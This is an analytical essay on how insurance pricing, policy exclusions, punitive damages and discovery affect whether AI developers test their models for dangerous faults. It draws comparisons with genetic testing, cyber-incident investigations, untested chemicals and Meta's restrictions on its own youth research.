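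Testing can pay even if the insurer gives only partial credit for a repair. If the premium for a repaired model is below £9 million, the developer pays less on average by testing than by remaining untested. The insurer only has to charge a little over £1 million less than it would for an unrepaired model, which is about the cost of the repair. With so little credit, though, testing would still be a large gamble for the developer.

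This assumes that a good result lowers the premium to £2 million. Some insurers might not offer a discount for a good result and would keep the premium at £6 million. On average, testing would then save the developer only £1 million if the insurer fully credited the repair, and would cost the developer £2 million if the insurer ignored the repair. The discount for a good result is therefore worth an average of £2 million to the developer, and credit for the repair is worth an average of £3 million.

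### Changing the assumptions

The developer could spend up to £3 million on the evaluation and still make a net gain if the insurer gives full credit for repairs and good results. If the insurer ignores repairs, even a cheap evaluation loses money.

The evaluation is worth less if the developer could make the repair without it, for example by ending every conversation after a hundred messages, whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose this limit costs £1 million, has the same effect on a dangerous model as the repair and makes no difference to a safe one. The average chance of a loss falls to 2.5 percent, so the total cost is £3.5 million if the insurer recognises the change. An evaluation would then save only another £500,000, because developers of safe models could skip the limit. This is the financial case for fixing first and testing later, but it does not apply to faults that engineers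 have to find before they can fix them.

An insurer might refuse to cover the developer after a bad result, even if the developer has repaired the model. The developer then saves the £3 million premium but faces an uninsured loss with the same expected cost, so its direct costs do not change on average. The extra harm comes from having no cover, for instance because business customers will not deal with an uninsured supplier. If losing those customers would cost £20 million, the developer should still test as long as the chance of refusal after a bad result is below 30 percent. Above that, the expected loss of business exceeds the £3 million that testing saves. If losing cover would cost £60 million, a 10 percent chance of refusal would be enough to cancel out the benefit.

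Testing is more likely to pay when the developer bears part of its own losses, because it then gains from a repair even if the insurer doesn't lower the premium for it. Suppose insurance covers half of the £100 million loss. Without testing, the developer pays a £3 million premium and expects to lose £3 million on the uninsured half, for a total of £6 million. After a bad result, it pays a £5 million premium and £1 million for the repair, and its expected uninsured loss is £1.5 million. After a good result, the premium and the expected uninsured loss are £1 million each. If the two results are equally likely, testing lowers the developer's average cost to £4.75 million.

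| Share of the loss insured | Average saving from testing if the insurer ignores the repair |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 80 percent | £0.2 million |
| 50 percent | £1.25 million |
| 20 percent | £2.3 million |
| None | £3 million |

If the insurer covers more than about 86 percent of the loss, the developer's own share is so small that the repair costs more than it saves the developer. Barigozzi and Henriet find that full insurance can weaken the incentive to take precautions even when the premium reflects them, because an insured person no longer fears a large uncovered loss.

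These figures suggest that insurance gives the biggest AI companies only a weak reason to avoid testing, since their possible liabilities far exceed their cover. The incentive not to test is stronger for a smaller company whose policy covers nearly everything it could be sued for.

Companies that could not pay their share are an exception. Suppose a start-up is worth £5 million and has insurance for half of the £100 million loss. Its owners can lose at most £5 million, so a £1 million repair that cuts the chance of the loss from 10 percent to 3 percent saves them only £350,000 on average. Unless the insurer gives credit for the repair, they have no financial reason to make it, and the people the chatbot harms would bear much of the cost of leaving the fault in place.

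## How else can knowledge cost a company its cover?

The calculations so far have assumed that an insurer will pay for the harm a fault causes if it knew about the fault and charged for it, but it may not. Liability policies contain several terms that depend on what the policyholder knew or should have foreseen, and some of them can remove cover even for a company that disclosed everything. Test results can also make a lawsuit more expensive, whether or not the company is insured.

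### Policy terms that depend on knowledge

General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, but in the United States it usually pays only for harm caused by an accident. If a chatbot update switches off the filter that detects suicidal users, and nobody notices until a user is hurt, that is an accident by almost any definition. If managers removed the filter because it was cutting conversations short, the insurer will say they acted on purpose, even though they didn't want anyone to be hurt.

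These policies also usually exclude injury that the insured "expected or intended". Most American courts ask what the insured itself had in mind, and many apply the exclusion only if it knew that harm was practically certain. If a test shows a developer that its chatbot helps users in despair to harm themselves in 6 percent of long conversations, and the chatbot has 1,000 such conversations a month, the developer can expect about 60 cases a month unless it changes the model. An insurer could argue that the developer knew injuries were practically certain, even though nobody could say who would be injured. A developer that had never run the test would not have this figure, so its ignorance would help protect its cover.

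Under the known-loss rule, a company cannot insure against a loss it knows has already happened or begun. If the developer learns a week before renewal that its chatbot has injured a particular user, the new policy will not cover that injury, even if the user sues a year later. A failed evaluation with simulated users reveals only a risk of loss, which is what people normally insure against. But some courts extend the rule to losses that were substantially certain to happen, and an insurer might argue that a high failure rate met that test.

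Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a company's products or services, although it often excludes bodily injury. It is usually a claims-made policy, which covers claims made during its term, whenever the underlying act took place. To stop companies from buying cover for claims they can already anticipate, insurers add a prior-knowledge exclusion, which typically removes cover for earlier acts that the insured knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, might lead to a claim.

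Many American courts apply this exclusion by asking what the insured knew and then whether a reasonable person who knew it would have expected a claim. Suppose a bank's automated help desk has given hundreds of customers wrong tax advice. The developer's managers have read a report about this, but they honestly believe that no one will sue. The exclusion would probably still apply. Unlike in a case about a breach of the duty of fair presentation, the insurer would not have to show that it would have charged more. Disclosing the report might not help unless the insurer agreed to cover the problem.

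English liability policies often require the policyholder to take reasonable precautions. Read literally, this condition would remove cover for negligence, the main thing companies buy liability insurance for. In *Fraser v Furman*, a 1967 case about an injured factory worker, the Court of Appeal held that an insurer could rely on such a condition only if the policyholder had recognised the danger and not cared whether it was averted. Under this rule, a developer that carelessly failed to test would keep its cover, while one that tested, saw the danger and ignored it might lose it.

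### Meta's insurers and the meaning of "accident"

On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court ruled in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that, because of the accident requirement, Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence against thousands of lawsuits about children's use of Facebook and Instagram. Insurers find it hard to win such a ruling, because American liability insurers normally have to pay for lawyers if there is any possibility that the policy covers the claim.

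Individuals had filed about 3,400 of the complaints on behalf of children, and school districts and local governments had filed about 1,700. Forty-three states were also plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to keep children engaged by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, and that this had led to addiction, depression and self-harm.

Judge Sheldon Rennie applied California law, under which there is no accident if the complaints allege only strictly deliberate conduct and describe no additional, unexpected and independent event that may have caused the harm.

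Meta pointed out that many of the plaintiffs had accused it of negligence, including by saying that it "should have known" its design would cause harm. The judge held that the label did not matter, because Meta had allegedly chosen features that would increase engagement, and such a choice is deliberate. Whether Meta meant to hurt anyone was irrelevant. To show a possible accident, Meta needed an allegation of something truly inadvertent, such as a misprint in an advertisement or a slip of a chainsaw, examples the judge took from earlier cases.

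Claims that Meta had negligently failed to warn users did not help it get cover either. The judge treated them as claims about misleading statements, which California courts do not regard as accidents, and as inseparable from Meta's design decisions. He added in a footnote that a failure to warn might in principle be a separate kind of negligence, but that Meta had not made that argument.

On the second question, the judge found that the alleged injuries were a foreseeable result of the design. Meta argued that other people had created the harmful posts, but the judge did not consider the posts an independent event because Meta's algorithms existed to deliver such posts to users.

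### Did Meta lose because of what it knew?

The judge ruled for the insurers on the meaning of "accident", relying on deliberate design and foreseeability. Because they had won on that point, he did not rule on any exclusion for expected or intended harm. Nor did he decide what Meta knew, and he said that its actual intent remained "fully unresolved". Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, suggests that claims of this kind give insurers grounds to refuse cover because they allege that Meta knew its features were harmful, which is not quite how the judge reasoned.

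If deliberate design is enough to rule out an accident, avoiding evaluations does not help a developer show that harm from its chatbot was accidental, because it designs the chatbot on purpose either way.

Knowledge could still matter on the second question. The Delaware Superior Court relied partly on a case about a contractor that knew moisture was a risk but underestimated it and laid flooring anyway. The damage was not an accident, because the contractor had taken a known risk. A developer that saw its model fail in 12 of 200 long conversations and released it anyway would closely resemble that contractor.

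An AI developer might have a better argument than Meta if it had not seen such a result. Nobody at the company writes a chatbot's replies, and the model may produce one that its engineers tried to prevent. The developer could argue that such a reply was an unexpected event, closer to a slip of the chainsaw than to a business decision. The argument gets weaker as more families sue over chatbots, because news of the lawsuits lets any developer foresee the danger. It also fails if the plaintiffs allege that the developer deliberately made the model agreeable so that people would keep talking to it.

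### Criticism and the appeal

Policyholders' lawyers think the ruling goes too far. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, object that a company could build a product negligently, without meaning to hurt anyone, and lose its cover because it designed the product deliberately. They argue that insurance is mainly for unintended results, but they also think later courts may confine the ruling to its unusual facts. In a brief quoted in Salimbene and Fliegel's *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (2026), Meta warned that on the insurers' theory "any 'deliberate choice' that eventually results in unintended or unforeseeable injury voids insurance".

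The criticism is strong on the first question, since almost every product results from deliberate choices. The second question is supposed to prevent the result Meta feared, by restoring cover when something unforeseen causes the harm. How much this protects companies depends on how readily judges call an injury foreseeable after it has happened. The judge drew on California cases about opioids and gun accessories, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026), which adds that insurers often make this argument when companies are sued over their products' effects on society.

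In March a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked the judge in the insurance case to reconsider his ruling. He replied in his *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) that a company can be negligent without having had an accident in the insurance sense. He also entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal, which it did on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

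Even if the decision survives, it concerns only whether the insurers must pay to defend the lawsuits, not whether they must pay any damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). A California court may also interpret California law differently. Google has won the right to argue a similar dispute there, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*.

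### Notice of circumstances

One common policy term rewards a company for finding a danger. Without it, a claims-made policy could leave a gap in cover. For example, a developer might discover a fault in November, renew its policy in December and receive the first lawsuit in March. The old policy wouldn't cover the lawsuit because it had already ended, and the new one may exclude it because the developer knew about the fault before renewing.

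Many claims-made policies therefore allow notice of circumstances, a report to the insurer of facts that may lead to a claim. If the notice is valid, the insurer treats any later claim arising from those facts as though it had arrived during the current policy. The wording varies, but a valid notice generally has to meet these conditions:

- The insurer must receive it before the policy ends. Some policies also require the company to send it promptly after learning the facts.
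- The company must know of specific facts. A general worry that AI is dangerous will not do.
- The facts must make a claim probable enough. Some policies accept facts that "may" lead to a claim, while others say "likely", which English courts have read as at least an even chance.
- The notice must contain enough detail. American policies often ask for the mistake, the dates, the injury and the names of possible claimants.

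A bad evaluation of an unreleased model would almost certainly not qualify as a circumstance the company can notify to its insurer, because the model cannot yet have harmed a customer. This is less clear if the chatbot is already on the market. Failures in 12 of 200 simulated conversations suggest that real users have encountered similar failures, and that may be enough under a policy that accepts notice of circumstances that "may" lead to a claim. An insurer that wants the names of those harmed and details of their injuries would probably reject the notice as speculation.

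The developer could strengthen its notice by searching its logs. If it finds a real user who was hurt after the model encouraged them to self-harm, it can give the insurer a date, an injury and a likely claimant. The search could save the developer's cover under this rule, although it could only damage that cover under most of the others.

Giving notice under the current policy is most valuable when the next policy will be worse. Many insurers are adding AI exclusions, so a developer that expects one at renewal has reason to test now and report what it finds. The developer in the opening example had the opposite incentive, to wait six weeks. If the new policy will have the same terms, the developer could instead test after renewal and give notice then, as long as its earlier suspicions do not trigger the prior-knowledge exclusion.

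A developer can still lose cover because of what it knows, even after giving its insurer notice. It must disclose the result when it renews, and the new insurer will probably exclude anything already reported to the old one. A vague notice can be worse than none, because the old insurer may reject it while the new one cites it as proof that the developer knew. A developer also can't safely leave the fault in place after giving valid notice. If the chatbot harms someone after the old policy ends, the old insurer can argue that this was a new mistake and not part of what the developer reported.

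### Test records in the hands of plaintiffs

An uninsured developer would escape these rules but would still have reason to worry about its records. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. An injured user's lawyers can obtain evaluation reports, emails and chat messages this way unless legal privilege protects them.

A report of 12 failures in 200 conversations would help those lawyers show that the developer could foresee the injury. If the report proposed a cheap repair that the developer did not make, it would also be strong evidence of negligence. And it might persuade a jury to award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. These usually require something worse than carelessness, such as consciously disregarding a danger, which is much easier to prove if the company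 had measured the danger. California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the company has to pay them itself.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

The economist Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) examined whether jurors punish companies for having analysed a risk. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered a case about a car accident. The versions of the case differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. In each version with an analysis, the company had concluded that the improvement was not worth making.

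Mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis. In some versions of the case, the company had followed the American road safety regulator's method, including the value it places on saving a life. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that such a company should not have been liable at all, yet the jurors still punished it. Companies that placed a higher value on life fared worse, apparently because jurors used that figure as a starting point for the award.

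Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors, partly because the company had compared the cost of a design change with that of burn injuries. A judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In another case, a jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost $100,000 in new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle to change, but an appeal court overturned the award.

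Another of his experiments concerned an airline that had declined to make a $2,000 repair to a cargo door. Its four versions, set out in Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), ranged from a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in damage to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a crash that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. The expected loss was always $1,500, so the repair cost more than it would save on average. Even so, 84 percent of participants voted for punitive damages. The figure was between 74 and 78 percent when only property was lost and about 95 percent when people died. Of about 90 judges given the same cases, roughly 30 percent voted for punitive damages, but 69 percent did so in the version with 290 deaths.

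Viscusi regards these votes as errors. Feigenson replies that jurors may simply value safety more than a cost-benefit calculation does, particularly when the repair costs only $500 more than the expected loss. He also points out that real juries are less severe than the experiments suggest. In a study of 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, they awarded punitive damages in 8.6 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. (ExxonMobil partly funded the research programme to which these experiments belonged, although Feigenson declined to hold that against it.)

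For an AI developer, the more important limitation is that none of these companies repaired the fault. The experiments show how people react to a company that measures a danger and decides to live with it, so they are not evidence that people punish a company for running a test, finding a problem and fixing it. The airline experiment also had no version in which the airline was unaware of the defect, so it cannot show that knowledge made matters worse.

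How a company presents its analysis may also matter. In the first of two experiments in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the economic analysis was presented at trial.

Hindsight could also make an ambiguous test result dangerous for a company. Viscusi asked one group of mock jurors whether a railway should take a certain risk, and they favoured taking it. Another group, asked to judge the same decision after an accident, awarded punitive damages. A developer that sees 2 alarming conversations out of 200 may reasonably be unsure what they mean, but a jury that hears about them after a death may see an obvious warning.

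### Not testing can be negligent too

A developer does not escape liability by never testing its models. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, so "we did not know" is a poor defence if a reasonable company would have found out. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it released a powerful model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it, and someone then used the model to write a computer worm that caused millions of dollars in damage.

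Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so each developer that adopts a test makes it harder for the others to justify skipping it. Public warnings from experts, and from the companies themselves, also help show that a danger was foreseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, and that different states may reach different answers. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the missing test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows what the test would have found.

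Ignorance therefore protects a company better against punitive damages than against an ordinary negligence claim. Even that protection may fail if an email shows that managers cancelled the test because they feared the result.

### How much of the incentive comes from insurance?

The example from the previous section can separate the two effects. The loss is still 100 million, but now in dollars, because punitive damages are mainly an American problem. As before, the model is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of the loss, or safe, with a 2 percent chance. A $1 million repair still cuts the dangerous model's chance of the loss to 3 percent.

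Now assume that a bad test result adds $50 million in punitive damages to any loss, even if the developer has repaired the model. This assumption is harsh, since a jury would probably view a company more favorably if it had tried to fix the fault. If the developer has insurance, it covers the $100 million but not the punitive damages. The table shows average costs, excluding the price of the test.

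| Developer's insurance | Never tests | Tests and repairs | Tests but does not repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $3.75 million | $8.5 million |
| Full, and the insurer credits the repair | $6 million | $3.75 million | $8.5 million |
| Full, but the insurer ignores the repair | $6 million | $7.25 million | $8.5 million |

Without insurance, testing and repairing saves the developer $2.25 million on average, even with the harsh jury. Never testing would be cheaper only if the punitive damages exceeded $200 million, twice the compensation. In this example, liability law penalises finding a fault and not repairing it.

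Full insurance doesn't change these figures if the insurer gives credit for the repair. If the insurer gives no credit, testing and repairing costs the developer $1.25 million more than never testing. Insurance without that credit shifts the comparison by $3.5 million, while the risk of punitive damages after a repair costs only $750,000 on average. A fully insured company's reason to avoid testing therefore comes mostly from how the insurer sets the premium.

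An insured company could do worse than the last column of the table shows. If an exclusion removed its cover because the company had known about the fault, it would have paid for a policy it could not use, and its average cost would rise to $13.5 million.

The largest AI developers, by contrast, carry most of their own risk. If insurance covers only a tenth of the $100 million, testing and repairing saves the company $1.9 million on average, even when the insurer ignores the repair. Such a company faces a bigger threat from how a jury might use its records than from its next premium, and it can reduce that threat considerably by fixing the problems it finds.

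These figures also hold only if a jury would not punish a developer for failing to test. If the jury added the same $50 million for that, never testing would cost $9 million on average, and testing and repairing would be cheaper in every row.

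## Has fear of disclosure stopped investigation in other fields?

A company may save money by staying ignorant of its risks, but that does not prove that companies do so. Genetic testing, cybersecurity, chemicals and social media provide some evidence of what happens when people fear that a finding will be used against them. Insurance is the main worry only in the studies of genetic testing. In the other fields, companies seem to have worried more about lawsuits, regulators and leaks.

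### Genetic tests and life insurance

People often say they would avoid a genetic test if insurers could see the result. In *Breast Cancer Risk Estimation and Personal Insurance*, a small Canadian study, 22 people (63 percent of those surveyed) said they would be reluctant to have genetic screening for breast cancer in that case. The article also cites stronger evidence from Keogh and colleagues, who studied whether people accepted a test. Participants were twice as likely to decline after learning how the test might affect their insurance.

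A 2025 survey, *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, found that 77 percent of counsellors had seen at least one patient turn down a test because of worries about life insurance. But each counsellor may have seen hundreds of patients. The share is much smaller when researchers count patients instead. In *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer*, 1,515 of 1,690 people accepted a test. Of the 142 who declined, 74 gave reasons, and only eight mentioned insurance or money. Lack of interest (25) and having too much else to deal with (18) were both more common reasons.

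Many of those patients were probably ill already, so a test result could help with their treatment, and an insurer would have asked about the illness anyway. Healthy people with a family history of disease have more insurance cover to lose. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (2023) includes 14 people who had not had a test. Seven said concerns about life insurance had a moderate or significant effect on their decision, and one wrote that "at the moment it is better to be in the dark". The sample is tiny, and people who answer a survey about insurance may worry about it more than most.

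Avoiding a genetic test to protect one's insurance can be dangerous. A woman interviewed for *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (2024), who had tested positive for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, said several relatives had refused testing for this reason and were also going without regular scans.

*How are genetic test results being used by Australian life insurers?* (2018) describes two women whom insurers turned down while they were waiting for test results. A 33-year-old man who planned to take a test for Huntington's disease also failed to get cover. The underwriter noted both the test and his family history, so the history alone may have been enough. These cases resemble the economic models in which keeping results confidential does not help, because the insurer can see that someone has tested.

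### What happened when governments restricted insurers?

UK insurers follow a voluntary code they agreed with the government. Under the 2018 version, they can consider a predictive genetic test result only for Huntington's disease, and only if someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance.

Australian insurers made a similar promise in 2019, with a limit of A$500,000 for death cover, but it does not seem to have reassured everyone. In the 2023 survey, 42 of the 54 people who had heard of the promise said it had not influenced their decision about testing, and one undecided person worried that it might not last beyond 2024.

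Parliament replaced the promise with a ban, which took effect on 8 October 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), life insurers may no longer ask for genetic test results, use results they have asked for, or ask whether someone intends to take a test. The duty of disclosure no longer covers this information, though insurers can still ask about diagnosed diseases. Applicants can volunteer a good result, and the insurer may use it with their written consent as long as it does not count against them. It is too early to know whether more Australians will take tests.

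*Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) compared how different American state genetic privacy laws affected testing for cancer risks. More people took tests where the law let them control who else saw the results, and fewer did where it required that they be warned about the privacy risks. Laws against genetic discrimination had no measurable effect. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the research by Keogh and colleagues, in which hearing about the risk was enough to put people off. A legal protection may do little if people do not know about it or do not trust it.

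These restrictions have probably cost insurers little, because few applicants had results to hide. In 2005, only 400 of 455,000 Australian insurance applications involved people who had taken genetic tests. Even if all of them had concealed a bad result, premiums would hardly have changed. The restrictions will cost insurers more as testing gets cheaper and more common.

### Cyberattacks and the missing report

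Investigations of cyberattacks are the closest parallel to AI evaluations. In both, a company has to examine its own software, the findings may show that it was careless, and insurers and future plaintiffs would like to read them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews about cyberattack investigations with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in.

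In American law, attorney-client privilege and work-product immunity can each keep an investigation report out of discovery. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and can extend to a consultant the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither is meant for a report that the company would have commissioned anyway to repair its systems. When a company claims protection, courts therefore look at who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, who read their report, and what it contained.

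This means that the features that make a report useful to engineers also make it harder to protect. If it recommends better defences and the whole security team reads it, it looks like ordinary business advice. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers respond by taking control of the investigation. They often do the following:

- hire a forensic firm that does not already know the client's network
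- limit direct contact between that firm and the client's staff
- tell the investigators not to recommend improvements
- restrict who can read the findings.

Even then, a judge may order the company to hand over the report, as a federal court did with Capital One in 2020. Lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report at all.

These lawyers often call themselves "breach coaches". *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (2022), by the same researchers, says that companies that suspect an attack increasingly call a lawyer before a security firm or their insurer. Outside lawyers directed 49 percent of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. Few of these lawyers are technical experts. One investigator recalled working for a company whose in-house lawyer specialised in property and did not understand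 what was going on.

Insurers helped create this system. The first breaches that companies had to report usually involved customers' personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs. Insurers therefore formed partnerships with law firms and brought lawyers in early. They later did the same for ransomware attacks, although those led to fewer lawsuits and legal fees made up less of the cost.

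When an insurer prices a policy, it wants to know as much as possible about the customer's weaknesses. After a breach, it may have to pay for any lawsuit, so it also has reason to avoid a damaging written record. But the lawyers handling the breach routinely refuse to give insurers written documents, because sharing them could end their legal protection. This makes it harder for insurers to learn which security measures work and to price the next customer's policy.

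Interviews can show that a practice is common, but not how many later attacks it caused. Schwarcz and colleagues had no comparison group of companies whose lawyers did not interfere, and forensic firms have a commercial reason to dislike lawyers who control their work. Lawyers can also argue that their clients would investigate less without confidentiality. Since a company usually has to find out how hackers got in before it can safely reopen its systems, the fear of lawsuits seems mainly to have limited what investigators write down and whom they tell. This is closest to the company in the earlier list of silences that tests without recording the results.

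### Chemicals that nobody tested

The law professor Wendy Wagner thinks that fear of liability can stop companies from investigating whether their products are harmful. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) begins with what an injured person must prove in an American court. A man with cancer who sues a chemical company must show that the chemical can cause his type of cancer and that it probably caused his own. Because cancer can take decades to appear and has many possible causes, he will need studies of laboratory animals or of other people exposed to the chemical.

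The manufacturer is usually in the best position to carry out those studies. Skipping them saves money and may leave the plaintiff without evidence, whereas if the results are bad, the manufacturer has paid for evidence the plaintiff can use against it. Good results may not help it much, because few people could sue successfully without any studies. A manufacturer that cares only about its costs therefore has reason to stay ignorant, even though no insurer is involved. Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that had skipped basic testing would have to show that its product did not cause the injury.

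She has since extended the argument beyond untested chemicals. In a 2004 article quoted in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, she wrote that companies facing high stakes also pay to discredit public research into the harm they may be causing. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), she points in particular to medical research, where academics have documented how companies distorted the scientific record.

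Manufacturers left many chemicals untested. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for basic toxicity data on about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes. It found a full set for only 7 percent and no data for 43 percent.

We cannot tell from those figures why companies skipped the tests. For most chemicals already on the market, no law required testing and few customers demanded it, so even a manufacturer with no fear of lawsuits might have decided not to pay for it. Pesticide makers could be sued too, but they had to test new products before selling them, and they did. This suggests that the lack of a legal requirement mattered at least as much as the fear of creating evidence.

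Wagner's argument largely survives another objection, that manufacturers already had a legal duty to test. In *Borel v Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about asbestos, a federal appeals court said that a manufacturer must test its products and know as much about them as an expert would. But this duty helps a plaintiff only if he can prove that the product made him ill, and he may not be able to prove that without a test the manufacturer never ran.

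### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had blocked, altered and deleted research on harm to young people, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets.

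Sattizahn said the restrictions followed a 2021 leak, in which another employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said researchers on sensitive subjects then had to show lawyers their plans, data and reports at every stage. He described a survey in which 44 percent of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks, and women reported more emotional distress than men. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

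He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. This arrangement would be of limited use to a company insured under UK law, because a reasonable search can include information that other people hold.

Cayce Savage was the only researcher at Meta assigned to study young people in virtual reality. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), her written answers to senators, she said that Meta's lawyers never let her study children under 13, even though the company was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets to 10. She read public app reviews instead to find out what was happening to these children. She said the lawyers told her the restrictions were meant to "mitigate risk" to Meta.

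Meta denied the allegations. A spokeswoman said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company said its lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that research leaders decided which studies to run. It said any deletion of information about children under 13 would have been to comply with privacy laws. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

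Savage replied that Meta had approved some studies that never took place, and that a total of 180 did not show what researchers could ask or report. She has a point about the number, because a company could run 180 studies and still avoid the three that worried it most. For the same reason, a long list of AI evaluations is not good evidence that a developer has looked for its worst problems.

### What the courts decided about the lawyers' advice

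Judges have examined four internal Meta documents about its social media platforms, separate from the headset research. They date from 2022 and 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ordered Meta to hand them over. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. The advice was to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them, and to block or redesign a study of teenagers' mental health.

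Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the advice in order to obscure its liability. She was not asked to decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

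In 2026 a federal court in California examined the same documents and decided that they were privileged. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that Meta had kept the earlier versions of the research, so nobody had destroyed evidence. The researchers had discussed changing a study proposal but left it alone, though they did change a set of slides. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see the changes.

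A state court in Los Angeles went further and held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as evidence about that research "is not destroyed and is not concealed in litigation". A lawyer can therefore privately advise a company against running a study. A company that follows this advice is much safer than one that runs the study and destroys a bad result, which can lead to severe penalties.

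The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends this kind of advice as routine, arguing that lawyers should check drafts for careless wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion. That is reasonable because it makes reports more accurate, but telling a researcher to avoid a question because the answer might be bad is harder to justify. In July the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to overturn the Washington order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

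The judge in the federal case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, later took a stricter view of lawyers' involvement in research. At a hearing on 21 August, she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and not privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She refused to bar Sattizahn's testimony in advance but doubted that his work on headsets was relevant to a case about social media.

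Meta settled with 47 states five days later. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the deal ended the trial before the jury could reach a verdict. So there was no ruling on whether Meta had suppressed its research. Scientific American reports that the settlement will also pay for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, so people outside the company will do some of the research.

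Neither the two researchers nor the judges suggested that Meta was worried about its insurance. Its insurers refused to defend it, but the court in *Hartford v Instagram* based its ruling on deliberate design. If the allegations are true, the leak and the lawsuits explain Meta's conduct better than concern about insurance does.

### What carries over to AI companies

The genetic studies provide the only direct evidence that fear of insurers discourages testing, but they are the hardest to apply to AI. Scans, drugs or surgery may reduce the danger from an inherited gene, but the patient still has the gene and may still pay a higher premium. An AI developer can often repair its model, so a bad result is more useful to it than to most patients, provided that the insurer takes the repair into account.

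People usually decide once whether to take a genetic test, for themselves and their family, while an AI developer has to decide whether to test every new version of its model. The developer's staff may also disagree with its decision, and they can complain to a regulator or leak documents, as Haugen did. This makes it harder for a company to stay ignorant in secret. But a company, unlike a family, can pay lawyers to set up review procedures that help it avoid learning about risks and that apply to hundreds of employees.

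A ban like Australia's would also work differently for AI. Life insurers can ignore genetic results because they spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of customers, few of whom have bad results. An insurer might cover only a handful of large AI developers, all of which have run evaluations. If it could not use the results of those evaluations, one dangerous developer could cost it more than all the others paid in premiums.

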